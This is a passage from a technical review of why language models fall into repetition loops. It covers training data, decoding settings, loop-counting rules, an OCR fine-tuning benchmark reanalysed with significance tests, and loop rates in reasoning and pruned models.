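In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in attention, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, attention concentrated on the first few tokens of the text and the most recent ones, a pattern they call V-shaped. Once a loop has filled the recent text, the model attends mostly to copies of the same passage. As the loop went on, attention to the repeated tokens kept rising and the entropy of the predictions fell towards zero. The researchers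 observed this pattern without altering it, so it might be either a cause or a consequence of looping.

### Repetition in the training text

Ordinary writing also contains repetition, which models may learn too strongly. In *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023), Li, Lan and colleagues sorted five collections of text by how often two-word sequences recurred, and trained separate GPT-2 models on the more and less repetitive parts. The models trained on more repetitive text generated more repetitive text, and under greedy decoding they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

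To test whether this was cause and effect, the researchers hid repeated phrases from the model's attention during training but kept the likelihood loss. On Wikipedia text, the share of repeated four-word sequences in greedy output fell from 32.6% to 2.1%, compared with 0.3% in human text. Hiding the same number of random tokens lowered it only to 22.7%. A version of Welleck and colleagues' unlikelihood training, which adds a penalty to the loss, lowered it to 22.9%.

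Li and colleagues conclude that the likelihood objective may not be the most important cause of loops. Their experiment shows that a model can loop far less without a new loss. However, the experiment changed both what the model learned from and what it could use for its predictions, and the model became worse at predicting real text, with perplexity rising from 22.0 to 28.3. Real articles repeat names and subjects, and a model that has learned to ignore earlier mentions will predict these less well.

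They also fine-tuned Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters on different collections, which is closer to ordinary SFT:

| Fine-tuning data | Repeated two-word sequences in the data | In greedy output | Repeated four-word sequences in greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% | 38.5% |
| Alpaca (instructions and answers) | 5.5% | 15.1% | 8.9% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia text | 9.7% | 41.6% | 32.3% |
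| Wikipedia text | 10.3% | 54.1% | 36.8% |

The same loss reduced repetition by more than two thirds with one dataset and hardly at all with another. Repetition in the data may not explain the whole gap, because Alpaca's answers also differ from Wikipedia articles in style and length. But a developer who wants to predict whether SFT will reduce looping should probably look at the training examples first.

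Self-reinforcement seems to matter less for these figures. Xu and colleagues' training method, DITTO, shows the model artificially repeated sentences and teaches it to give each further repeat a lower probability than the one before. In Li and colleagues' comparison, DITTO reduced repeated four-word sequences only from 32.6% to 28.3%. Many of the repeats they counted may have been too scattered to develop into a self-reinforcing loop.

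### Entering a loop and staying in it

Lee and colleagues, who studied loops in compressed Llama models, separate the chance of entering a loop from the chance of staying in it. They give the bound

P(loop) ≤ R · ρ^ℓ

where R is the chance that generation enters a repeating state before the length limit, ρ is the highest chance of staying in such a state for one more step, and ℓ is the number of steps in a row that it takes for the output to count as a loop.

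Suppose ℓ is 100. If the model stays in the loop with probability 0.99 at each step, it completes all 100 steps with probability 0.37. If it stays with probability 0.95, that falls to 0.006. With an entry risk of 10%, at most 3.7% of outputs would loop in the first case and 0.06% in the second. Raising the chance of leaving at each step from 1% to 5% therefore reduces looping much more than halving the entry risk, which would only halve these percentages.

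The bound has two weaknesses. It covers only one loop entry per output, although a text that escapes could fall into another loop. It also uses the highest value of ρ, which self-reinforcement can push so close to 1 that the bound no longer constrains how long the loop lasts. Chen and Wang avoid the second problem by multiplying the actual probabilities at each step. These usually rise with every repeat, so the chance of escaping is usually highest early on.

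Lee and colleagues also show what determines ρ under top-p sampling, which only draws from the most probable tokens. Let a be the total probability of the tokens in this set that continue the loop. The total for those that leave it is the escape mass, e. Then

ρ = a / (a + e)

Suppose the top-p threshold is 0.9, the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.85, and the next most probable token, which would end the loop, has a probability of 0.06. Both tokens are in the sampling set, so the model continues the loop with a probability of 0.85/0.91, or about 0.93. If the first token's probability rises to 0.90, it reaches the threshold on its own. No other token can then be sampled, so the loop cannot end at this step. Making other tokens more probable helps only if they enter the set.

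Changing two tokens at the start of a loop can prevent it. Lee and colleagues generated 1,000 texts with an uncompressed Llama model and found where the repetition began in each loop. They replaced the first two tokens there with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, then let the model continue. With sampling, the share of texts that looped fell from 5.9% to 0.7%. With greedy decoding, it fell from 26.6% to 10.8%.

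Some of the improvement under sampling probably came from the new random draw, since a second attempt might have avoided the loop even without the replacement. The greedy result is better evidence, because greedy decoding would otherwise have produced the same loop again. Still, about two in five of the greedy loops persisted or gave way to new ones, so loops in these texts must have been able to start in more than one way.

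In reasoning models, a loop can begin well before the first exact repeat. Duan and colleagues found that the text often starts by making the same point in different words. They trained a simple classifier on the network's hidden states to detect this stage. Across eight models, it caught between 64% and 76% of loops, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens before the exact repetition started, but it also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs. Changing two tokens at the first exact repeat may be too late to stop loops like these.

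### Can one neuron stop a loop?

If self-reinforcement relied on a few parts of the network, developers might be able to disable them. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* with Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google that often loop when listing many facts. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model got most of the first 47 right and then wrote "Volans" for each of the remaining 41. This looks like the choice in Pipis and colleagues' proposition between a name that the model cannot recall and one that is easy to repeat.

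The researchers ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the repeated token, then edited the weights and counted loops again. In the smallest model, reversing the effect of a single neuron removed all 13 loops in 128 outputs. But they had chosen that neuron using the same prompts and random seeds. On 96 new outputs, loops fell only from 6 to 4, because the edit removed five and introduced three. The number of outputs that ended on their own also fell, from 90 to 81.

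Larger edits did better. Loops fell from 46 to 12 out of 384 new outputs when the researchers changed two neurons in the smallest model, three in the next and 1,062 in the largest, and switched off three groups of neurons (called experts) in the fourth. All of these loops came from reworded versions of prompts used to choose the edits, so it is unclear how far the result extends to other tasks. In the fourth model, random edits of the same size worked about as well as the chosen ones.

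The rankings also changed from one loop to another, even within the same model and prompt, so a single loop mechanism that could be switched off seems unlikely. The edits also do not supply the missing fact. When allowed longer outputs, the two larger Gemma models often kept correcting their answers about a title they could not recall, without ever repeating a line exactly. In Qwen3.5-4B, editing 100 neurons removed the detected repetition from 111 outputs, but 54 of those still ran to the length limit.

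### Why decoder settings only contain the problem

Raising the temperature makes it easier to leave a loop, but it doesn't correct the model's errors in predicting the next step. Pipis and colleagues showed this on the hard puzzle, using training walks that sometimes took a wrong path and came back. At a temperature of 1, the model no longer got badly stuck and solved about 72% of the puzzles, but its walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. When the model's errors were small to begin with, the walks were about the right length, so raising the temperature can be a good enough remedy in such cases.

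Sampling at a temperature of 1 did not stop every loop in the tests by Duan and colleagues. Models still repeated digits on tasks such as long division and calculating square roots to many decimal places. Higher temperatures also tend to make careful reasoning less accurate, and in OCR they would cause more misread characters.

Top-p sampling can make a loop impossible to leave by removing every token except the one that continues it. Chen and Wang prove that, with a threshold above 0.5, this happens at a given token exactly when the probability of continuing the loop reaches the threshold. The loop is inescapable only if this happens at every token of the repeated passage. With a threshold of 0.9, between 71% and 100% of their test passages were inescapable during the last ten repeats they measured, depending on the model. A low temperature makes this worse if the software applies it before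 top-p. At a temperature of 0.7, a probability of 0.823 is enough to reach the 0.9 threshold.

Turning off top-p does not help much by itself. Chen and Wang asked two models for structured output such as tables and lists, 360 times each, at a temperature of 0.6. With the usual settings, 59 outputs from the first model and 54 from the second looped until they reached the length limit. With no cut-off on which tokens could be sampled, the counts were 53 and 40. The models could then leave a loop at any point, but the chance was often so small that they reached the length limit first.

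A repetition penalty with a maximum only raises the probability that the looping token must reach to trap the model. With top-p at 0.9, subtracting 1 from the token's score raises this threshold from 0.9 to 0.961, and subtracting 3 raises it to 0.9945. After enough repeats, many models give the token an even higher probability. A stronger penalty can damage other text. When Lazaridis and colleagues set a repetition penalty of 1.30 on one Gemma 4 model, 22 of 30 attempts at a Rust program ran to the length limit, with invented commands in place of the standard ones. The model also began to refuse requests with "I cannot help with thus".

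DRY, a more selective method invented by Weidmann, penalizes a token only if it would continue a passage that has already appeared, and the penalty grows exponentially with the length of the match. Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't Repeat Yourself* that DRY cut by 47% the share of tokens that extend an earlier passage of at least four tokens. To protect formatting, DRY stops matching at line breaks, colons, quotation marks and asterisks, so a loop made of short lines never produces a long match. Chen and Wang found 199 loops that survived DRY, all with at most seven tokens between such marks. These marks are common in tables, forms and other structured text.

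The two papers disagree about whether mathematics performance falls. Weidmann and colleagues found no measurable drop in a 70-billion-parameter model's scores on school mathematics problems. Chen and Wang tested smaller models and measured a drop of 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points on two sets of mathematics problems, which they attribute to derivations reusing the same expressions. Model size may account for some of the difference.

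Chen and Wang propose a penalty that grows with the number of times a passage has recurred rather than with its length. When they used it in place of DRY's penalty, only one of 1,800 structured outputs looped until it reached the limit, and math accuracy returned to normal. The new penalty still interfered with repetition that the user wanted. On a test where two models had to copy repetitive text exactly, they succeeded 126 and 120 times out of 160 with the usual settings, 76 and 62 times with the new penalty, and 29 and 17 times with DRY. An OCR model faces the same kind of task whenever a page contains the same line many times.

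## How loops are counted, and what an OCR benchmark found

Pages that really do repeat a line many times also make loops harder to count. Software usually does the counting, and it needs a rule to distinguish loops from repetition that belongs in the text. Researchers use very different rules, so loop rates are hard to compare unless they were measured with the same rule.

### What counts as a loop

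Cardoso and colleagues count a completion as a loop if it reaches the limit of 8,192 tokens and also contains repeated n-grams (runs of tokens). They do not give the length of the runs or the number of repeats. Pipis and colleagues look for a run of 30 tokens that appears at least 20 times, whether or not the response reaches its limit. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) uses a looser rule for the company's small language models, under which a section has to repeat at least four times, over at least 60 characters. Lee and colleagues find the run of 4 to 16 tokens that takes up the largest share of the output, and count a loop if that share exceeds 30%.

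Suppose an OCR model gets stuck on the gazette line "São Paulo, 74 (217) - 229". The line and its separator come to 29 characters, so four copies count as a loop under Liquid AI's rule. If each copy takes about 15 tokens, it takes 21 copies under Pipis and colleagues' rule and about 500 under Cardoso and colleagues' rule, because there the model has to keep going until the limit. If the model wrote the line ten times and then returned to the page, that would be a loop under Liquid AI's rule but not under the other two. It would also be a loop under the 30% rule if the whole output were shorter than about 500 tokens, since ten copies take up about 150.

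Lee and colleagues need a rule that works on short text, since the model writes only 100 tokens in their main test. A 16-token sentence that appears twice covers 32% of that text, so a single repeat can count as a loop. But 100 tokens are too few to show whether the model would have kept repeating. A rule that requires 20 copies of a 30-token run would find almost nothing in these texts, because that many copies fit into 100 tokens only if they overlap, which requires a repeating unit of at most three tokens.

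A loose rule can count ordinary reuse of text as a loop. When Pipis and colleagues relaxed their rule to 10 tokens appearing 10 times, the loop rate under greedy decoding rose from 30% to 84% for OpenThinker3-1.5B and from 4% to 49% for the larger QwQ-32B. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a derivation that kept using the same algebraic expression. The small model loops more than seven times as often as the large one under the strict rule, but less than twice as often under the loose one.

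Making a strict rule stricter matters less, but it can still change which of two models loops more. Pipis and colleagues write that the order of their models stays the same when they vary the rule slightly, which is nearly right. If the 30-token run has to appear 60 times instead of 20, the loop rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs drops from 37% to 22%, below that of OpenThinker3-1.5B, which drops only from 30% to 27%. The larger model's rate may drop more because it repeats longer passages. A passage can appear 60 times within the 30,000-token limit only if it is no longer than about 500 tokens.

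Exact matching also misses loops that change slightly each time. Lazaridis and colleagues describe an output where every line of a list repeats the same phrase but the line number and last word change. Their main detector missed it because it requires exactly the same tokens at a regular interval. They added a check for a phrase of 8 to 120 characters that repeats at least four times at the end of the output, and they record numbered lists that loop this way as a separate kind of loop.

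Requiring the output to reach the length limit avoids many false alarms. A model that copies a repetitive financial table correctly will finish the table and stop. The longest reference transcription in the DharmaOCR benchmark has about 18,300 characters, which probably fits into 8,192 tokens, so a transcription without a loop should rarely reach the limit. *LoopGuard* (2026), which proposes a way to break loops during generation, similarly counts a loop only if the text has little variety, compresses unusually well and comes close to its limit of 2,500 tokens. Such rules can miss a model that repeats itself for thousands of tokens and then recovers.

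Reaching the token limit does not prove that a model is looping. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, tested a Qwen model on 1,000 questions in Greek with a limit of 1,536 tokens. It failed to reach a final answer on 670 and scored 20.8. With a limit of 4,096 tokens it scored 77.2, so most of the unfinished answers had just needed more tokens.

### Longer text contains more repeats

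Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. They once believed that fine-tuning had made a model loop 29 times less, but later withdrew the claim because the fine-tuned model also wrote much less. In one comparison, the median length of the reasoning text fell from 1,010 words to 150 after fine-tuning, with no change in accuracy.

They had tried three definitions of looping, but all three mostly measured length. The number of repeats per token correlated with the number of words at 0.44 to 0.85. The number of repeats within a fixed-size window correlated with it at 0.86 to 0.95 when the whole text was shorter than the window.

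Dividing the number of repeats by the length of the text doesn't fully correct for length, because each new word in a long text has more earlier words that it could repeat. A text of 150 words contains 11,175 pairs of words, and one of 1,010 words contains 509,545. If every pair had the same small chance of matching, the longer text would contain about 46 times as many matches, or nearly seven times as many per word. A model could therefore appear to repeat itself far less after fine-tuning just because short training examples led it to write shorter texts. Long examples could have the opposite effect.

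Kirouane and Petrocheilos now drop or redefine any measure of behaviour that correlates with length at 0.6 or more. This removed three of their seven measures, including the one behind the withdrawn claim. The rule protects against false findings, but it would also reject some sound ones. A real loop usually runs to the length limit, so even a perfect loop detector's results would correlate with length.

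Instead of a loop rate, they report how often a model writes at least three times the median length on easy questions. A question is easy if at least 80% of the compared models answer it correctly. The original model did this on 98% of easy questions, and the fine-tuned ones on between 0.2% and 12%. Comparing lengths on the same question is an improvement, but most of the compared models were fine-tuned versions that wrote briefly, so they largely determine the median. A model that typically writes 1,010 words where others write 150 will exceed three times the median on almost every question, whether it loops or not.

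Cardoso and colleagues' rule is less exposed to this problem because it doesn't count a long, healthy transcription that ends by itself. It is still somewhat exposed, since a model that writes more tokens per page has more opportunities to enter a loop, even if the risk at each token stays the same.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos also applied a repetition penalty, which suppressed loops in both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original model's accuracy fell by 0.4 percentage points, which is within the noise, while the fine-tuned model's fell by 9.7. They conclude that the original model repeats itself when it has no content to add, while the fine-tuned model's repeated phrases are part of its argument.

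The languages might also explain the difference. The models split Greek words into more pieces, using 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word as in English, so a token penalty would repeatedly affect common word fragments. The fine-tuned model reasoned in Greek and the original mostly in an English-based mixture, so the penalty could have disrupted the fine-tuned model more even if neither relied on repetition. Under either explanation, a penalty that was harmless before fine-tuning may be harmful afterwards, so operators should test it again.

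### How Cardoso and colleagues trained and tested their models

Cardoso and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Three were general models that can read images: Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct and gemma-3-4b-it. The other two were already specialised for OCR. Other developers had made olmOCR-2-7B by fine-tuning the 7B Qwen model and Nanonets-OCR2-3B by fine-tuning the 3B one.

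The corpus contained 39,680 pages, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. It included forms, tables, double columns, handwriting and poor scans. The researchers trained on one part and kept the rest for choosing between models. They do not give the sizes of the two parts, but the later DPO stage used all the held-out pages and half of the training pages, 23,726 in total. This implies about 31,900 training pages and 7,800 held-out ones.

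They trained each model both with full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and with LoRA. Full fine-tuning used three passes through the training pages. LoRA used four passes and a learning rate ten times as high, which scales up each update. At 32 pages per update, that is about 3,000 updates for full fine-tuning and 4,000 for LoRA. They chose these settings for stable training and good validation performance, and do not mention loops as a criterion.

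The test used 496 other pages. Of these, 363 came from ESTER-Pt, a public benchmark of text recognition in Portuguese, and 50 from BRESSAY, a collection of handwritten texts. The other 83 were legal and administrative documents. Several language models transcribed these, and people then checked every page. The score for a transcription is

score = (Levenshtein ratio + BLEU) / 2

The Levenshtein ratio depends on how many single-character changes would turn the model's text into the reference, so it falls with every misspelling or missing accent. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two texts share, and it falls when the model drops or reorders passages. A perfect transcription scores 1 on both.

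A loop also lowers the score, because its thousands of surplus tokens far outnumber the correctly transcribed ones. If a looping page scores close to zero, each additional loop can lower the average over 496 pages by at most about 0.002, so a few more loops would hardly change it.

### Scores rose in all ten runs, and loop rates in three

The table gives the score and the loop rate before fine-tuning and after each kind of SFT.

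| Model | Score before | Loop rate before | Score, LoRA | Loop rate, LoRA | Score, full | Loop rate, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.823 | 1.41% | 0.926 | 0.60% | 0.928 | 1.01% |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 0.791 | 2.62% | 0.810 | 1.01% | 0.917 | 1.61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.839 | 2.42% | 0.845 | 2.02% | 0.904 | 1.61% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.549 | 0.60% | 0.786 | 4.03% | 0.819 | 3.23% |
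| gemma-3-4b-it | 0.214 | 33.96% | 0.354 | 52.02% | 0.640 | 16.13% |

All ten runs improved the score. Seven also lowered the loop rate, but both runs with Qwen2.5-VL-3B and the LoRA run with gemma-3-4b-it raised it.

Dharma-AI's article mentions only one of these rises, from 0.60% to 3.23%, and omits the LoRA runs. With those included, there are three rises in ten runs, across two model families. This strengthens the company's claim that transcription skill and resistance to loops can change independently, and it makes a rise after SFT seem less unusual.

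In the most extreme example, the gemma LoRA run, the model looped on more than half of the pages, yet its average score rose from 0.214 to 0.354. If looping pages score about zero, the average on the remaining pages rose from 0.32 to 0.74, close to the 0.76 after full fine-tuning. So the LoRA model seems to have read the pages it finished nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned one, and most of the gap between their overall scores came from loops. However, the pages a model finishes may be the easier ones, and different models finish different pages.

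The two gemma runs also show that the loss alone does not determine whether fine-tuning reduces loops. Both started from the same model and minimized the same likelihood loss on the same kind of examples, but full fine-tuning halved the loop rate while LoRA raised it by half. The runs differed in which weights they could change, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. The researchers report one setting for all five LoRA runs, and it may have suited gemma badly.

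For olmOCR and Nanonets, the LoRA runs ended with slightly lower loop rates than full fine-tuning, although the LoRA version of Nanonets transcribed much less accurately.

The table contains another possible case of fine-tuning that increased loops. Nanonets-OCR2-3B is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Before any training by Dharma-AI, it looped on 2.62% of pages, compared with 0.60% for the original, though it also scored far higher, at 0.791 against 0.549. So two organisations fine-tuned the same general model for OCR, and both produced a better transcriber that looped more. Dharma-AI attributes the original's low loop rate to outputs that were too generic and short to start looping. The other OCR model, olmOCR-2-7B, looped slightly less than the Qwen model it was built from, but its developers had also used reinforcement learning.

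### Which changes are larger than chance

The test set has 496 pages, so 0.60% is only three pages and 3.23% is sixteen. Gemma's starting rate of 33.96% does not correspond to a whole number of pages, and the nearest is 168.

Cardoso and colleagues report no significance tests for these changes, so the p-values below come from applying Fisher's exact test to the page counts. Each is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models had the same true loop rate. A small p-value therefore means that chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

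| Model | Looping pages before | After full SFT | p | After LoRA SFT | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR-2-7B | 7 | 5 | 0.77 | 3 | 0.34 |
| Nanonets-OCR2-3B | 13 | 8 | 0.38 | 5 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12 | 8 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3 | 16 | 0.004 | 20 | 0.0004 |
| gemma-3-4b-it | about 168 | 80 | below 0.001 | 258 | below 0.001 |

The decreases for olmOCR, Nanonets and Qwen2.5-VL-7B are all small enough to be due to chance. The only clear decrease is gemma's under full fine-tuning, whereas all three increases are clear. With ten comparisons, there is about a 40% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05 by luck, so a stricter threshold of 0.005 is reasonable. Even the weakest increase, from 3 pages to 16, has a p-value just below that.

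The counts are too small to rule out a real reduction. Together, olmOCR, Nanonets and Qwen2.5-VL-7B looped on 32 pages before training, 21 after full fine-tuning and 18 after LoRA. Treating these as three separate sets of pages gives p-values of about 0.17 for full fine-tuning and 0.06 for LoRA. This evidence is suggestive at best, and the calculation is rough because all three models read the same pages and two of them are closely related. The data are compatible with SFT removing a third of the loops in these models or having no effect.

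Fisher's test also treats the pages before and after training as two independent samples, although they are the same pages. A paired test would be better. It compares only the number of pages on which the model started to loop after training with the number on which it stopped. The published totals do not include these numbers, so an exact result would require the outcome for every page.

The totals do, however, limit the possible results of a paired test. Qwen2.5-VL-3B went from 3 looping pages to 16. If all three original pages kept looping, 13 pages started looping and none stopped, which gives a p-value of 0.0002. If all three stopped, 16 pages started and 3 stopped, which gives a p-value of 0.004. The rise is therefore significant whichever pages looped.

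By the same reasoning, the small falls under full fine-tuning would not become significant. In the most favourable case for Nanonets, where five pages stopped looping and none started, the p-value is 0.06. The most favourable cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and olmOCR give 0.13 and 0.5. Among the LoRA runs for these three models, only the Nanonets run could have a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. It would be 0.008 if eight pages stopped looping and none started.

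These tests don't account for random variation between training runs, because each configuration was trained only once. Another run with the same settings would shuffle the pages differently and, with LoRA, start from different random weights. A small p-value therefore means that two particular models probably differ on pages like these, but not that training them again would produce the same difference.

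Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured how much this can matter by training one configuration three times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any effect of data or method they had measured in a single run. The share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%, while the typical length of the reasoning hardly changed. They do not report loop rates for the three runs, and their task was reasoning in Greek, not OCR, so these figures cannot serve as error bars for the OCR models. The figures do show that the rates of some failures can vary more than tenfold between runs with the same data and settings.

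Loop counts in OCR also seem sensitive to small changes in a model. Cardoso and colleagues compressed their final Nanonets model, which had also been through DPO, by storing its numbers less precisely. With an 8-bit floating-point format, the model looped on one page, as it had before compression. With 8-bit integers, it looped on nine, although its score fell only from 0.921 to 0.903. That eight-page increase is at least as large as every fall in the table except gemma's.

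The two rises for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, of 13 and 17 pages, are larger still and come from separate training runs. But both are measured from the same starting count of three pages, which is uncertain. Three loops in 496 pages are compatible with a true rate between about 0.1% and 1.8%. If the true rate were 1.8%, SFT would have roughly doubled it, whereas the published percentages suggest a five- to sevenfold increase.

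## Loop rates after fine-tuning in reasoning and compressed models

Cardoso and colleagues published loop rates for the same model before and after SFT, but few developers do. Most evidence from outside OCR compares finished models with one another, and the results depend heavily on what the models learned to write.

### Instruction tuning reduced repetition in older models

SFT on ordinary instructions seems to make models repeat themselves less. In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues gave models the start of a list, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". The rings have only five colours, and none of the 95 questions in the main test had more than 15 right answers, so a model that continued the list past those answers had to repeat items or invent them. The researchers used greedy decoding and counted each item as correct, repeated or invented.

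As models in the Pythia family grew, the average number of repeated items fell from 16.4 to 9.7, and the number of invented items rose from 2.9 to 6.2. The pattern held when the researchers removed the number 25 from the prompt. Instruction tuning, longer pretraining and higher temperature also led to fewer repeats and more inventions.

Instruction tuning had a much weaker effect in Dolly, a version of Pythia trained only with SFT, than in the chat versions of Llama and OLMo. The chat models had more fine-tuning, including training on preferences, so SFT may account for only part of the change. A repeated list item is also a milder fault than an endless loop. Still, the result agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that Llama 2 repeated itself far less after fine-tuning on Alpaca's instructions and answers.

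### Reasoning models brought loops back

Reasoning models learn from long worked solutions in which the writer restates facts, doubts a step and starts again. Pipis and colleagues measured how often nine of these models loop on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. They generated 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty. The table gives loop rates under greedy decoding, using their strict rule for what counts as a loop.

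| Model | Loop rate |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The four "R1-Distill" models learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the two OpenThinker3 models from QwQ-32B's. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned QwQ-32B's probabilities exactly, it would loop in 4% of its answers instead of 30%. Pipis and colleagues therefore see errors in learning, like those in their graph puzzles, as a key cause of loops.

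The gap between 30% and 4% is too large to be chance, even if each problem counts only once. Counted that way, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on about 18 of 60 problems and QwQ-32B on about 2, which gives a p-value below 0.001 in Fisher's exact test. The 20 answers to each problem add little information beyond the first because greedy decoding gives nearly the same answer each time. Some variation remains in practice, since QwQ-32B produced two different continuations when the researchers had it continue one text five times.

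Most of the models also looped more on harder problems. For each model, the researchers compared the 20 problems with the lowest accuracy at a temperature of 0.8 to the 20 with the highest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its greedy answers to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. This fits the idea that a model repeats itself when it cannot find the next step. But hard problems also tend to need longer answers, which leave more room for a loop to start.

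The two Phi-4 models, by contrast, looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it and then repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they ran out of tokens. They reached this stage more often on easy problems.

### What released models cannot show

Measuring the effect of SFT on looping would require the loop rate of OpenThinker3-1.5B before its SFT. The loop rate of its teacher, QwQ-32B, is a poor substitute because QwQ-32B has about 20 times as many parameters and a different training history. Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less within each family, but size explains only part of the differences in the table. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B loops almost four times as often as OpenThinker3-7B and nine times as often as QwQ-32B, which is the same size. These models differ in training data, amount of training and use of reinforcement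 learning, any of which could be responsible.

Pipis and colleagues also tested four instruction-tuned models. Phi-4 and the Qwen model for mathematics looped very little, and the other two looped less than the corresponding reasoning models. Comparing Phi-4 with Phi-4-reasoning is most informative, because Microsoft made the second by fine-tuning the first on reasoning examples from OpenAI's o3-mini. This SFT apparently raised the model's loop rate from very low to 43%.

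The researchers used a looser rule for the instruction-tuned models, counting a loop after 10 copies of a run instead of 20, so the difference in rules cannot explain why these models looped less. Answer length might explain it. Phi-4 had a limit of 14,000 tokens and the mathematics model only 3,000, and instruction-tuned models write shorter answers anyway. If two models both have a 1 in 20,000 chance of starting a loop at each token, the one that writes 1,000 tokens will loop in about 5% of its answers, and the one that writes 10,000 in about 39%. SFT on long solutions could therefore raise the loop rate without raising the risk at any single token. In that case, the remedy might be shorter reasoning rather than a different loss.

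A second survey, by Duan and colleagues, includes several pairs of models that share a starting point. They wrote 700 tasks that tend to provoke loops, including long division, square roots, the Tower of Hanoi and logical paradoxes, and counted loops of digits separately from loops of whole statements. The models sampled their answers instead of using greedy decoding.

| Starting model | Further trained model | Digit loops, before and after | Statement loops, before and after |
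|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | Gemma-2-27B-it | 13.5% → 25.0% | 2.1% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Qwen3-8B | 20.6% → 18.9% | 1.7% → 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B-base | Qwen3-14B | 20.6% → 22.0% | 0.2% → 5.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 20.6% → 9.1% | 1.7% → 6.3% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 27.8% → 29.9% | 13.4% → 12.0% |

Instruction tuning removed Gemma's statement loops but nearly doubled its digit loops. But training for reasoning made the Qwen models repeat statements much more often. A single loop rate covering both kinds would hide these differences.

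Two of the models in the table started from Qwen3-8B-base, which had a total loop rate of 22.3%. DeepSeek trained one on worked solutions from a newer version of R1, and its total rate fell to 15.4%, although statement loops became more than three times as common. In Alibaba's own reasoning version, the total rate rose to 29.3%. DeepSeek's model is the closest this survey has to a test of SFT alone, and its result shows that training on long reasoning need not increase loops overall.

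Duan and colleagues find no significant link between model size and looping across all their models, whereas Pipis and colleagues find a clear one within families. Separating statement loops from digit loops explains part of this disagreement. In the Qwen3 reasoning models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, statement loops fell with size, from 10.4% to 5.4% and then 4.3%, while digit loops rose from 18.9% to 22.0% and then 26.4%. The mathematics problems in the AIME survey probably produced mostly statement loops, so its results would have shown the fall in statement loops but not the rise in digit loops.

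Both surveys found that the light round of reinforcement learning that turned Phi-4-reasoning into Phi-4-reasoning-plus hardly changed its loop rate. The second survey is better evidence because it used 700 tasks, on which the two models' overall loop rates were 41.2% and 41.9%. The first used only 60 problems, so it could easily have missed a real change of ten percentage points. Both results come from one model and a small amount of training, so they are weak evidence about reinforcement learning that targets loops directly.

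A newer example is *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. Its developers ran SFT for one pass over about 41 billion tokens, with a quarter of the data repeated from earlier training to preserve existing skills. After SFT, the models looped at an average rate of 13.8%. A short preference-training stage then reduced this to 1.2%. The developers describe the loops as a failure that SFT introduces. Establishing that would require the loop rate before SFT as well, but the 13.8% figure does show that loops remain common after SFT on a very large and varied collection.

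The developers of Jais 3 had also filtered repetitive answers out of several of their datasets, including those for country knowledge and translation. This makes it less likely that the models copied loops from their training examples, although the filters did not cover the entire collection and would not remove a solution that reconsiders the same step several times in different words.

### Pruned models after fine-tuning

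Developers usually fine-tune compressed models too, to restore skills damaged by removing parts of the network. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned their pruned Llama models on Alpaca, then had each model continue Wikipedia passages for 200 tokens.

| Model | Loop rate, top-p sampling | Loop rate, greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.9% | 26.6% |
| Narrower layers, then fine-tuned | 12.4% | 63.1% |
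| Fewer layers, then fine-tuned | 15.4% | 63.7% |

The pruned models looped more than twice as often as the original under both decoding methods. This increase cannot be attributed to SFT, because the models were pruned as well as fine-tuned. Separating the two effects would require two more models, one only pruned and one only fine-tuned.

Li and colleagues' experiment partly fills this gap, because they trained an unpruned Llama 2 model on Alpaca and it became less repetitive. If fine-tuning would also reduce repetition in Lee and colleagues' model without pruning, then pruning caused the extra loops and fine-tuning removed some of them, but not enough to return to the original rate. The two teams used different models and measures, so this is only the more likely explanation.

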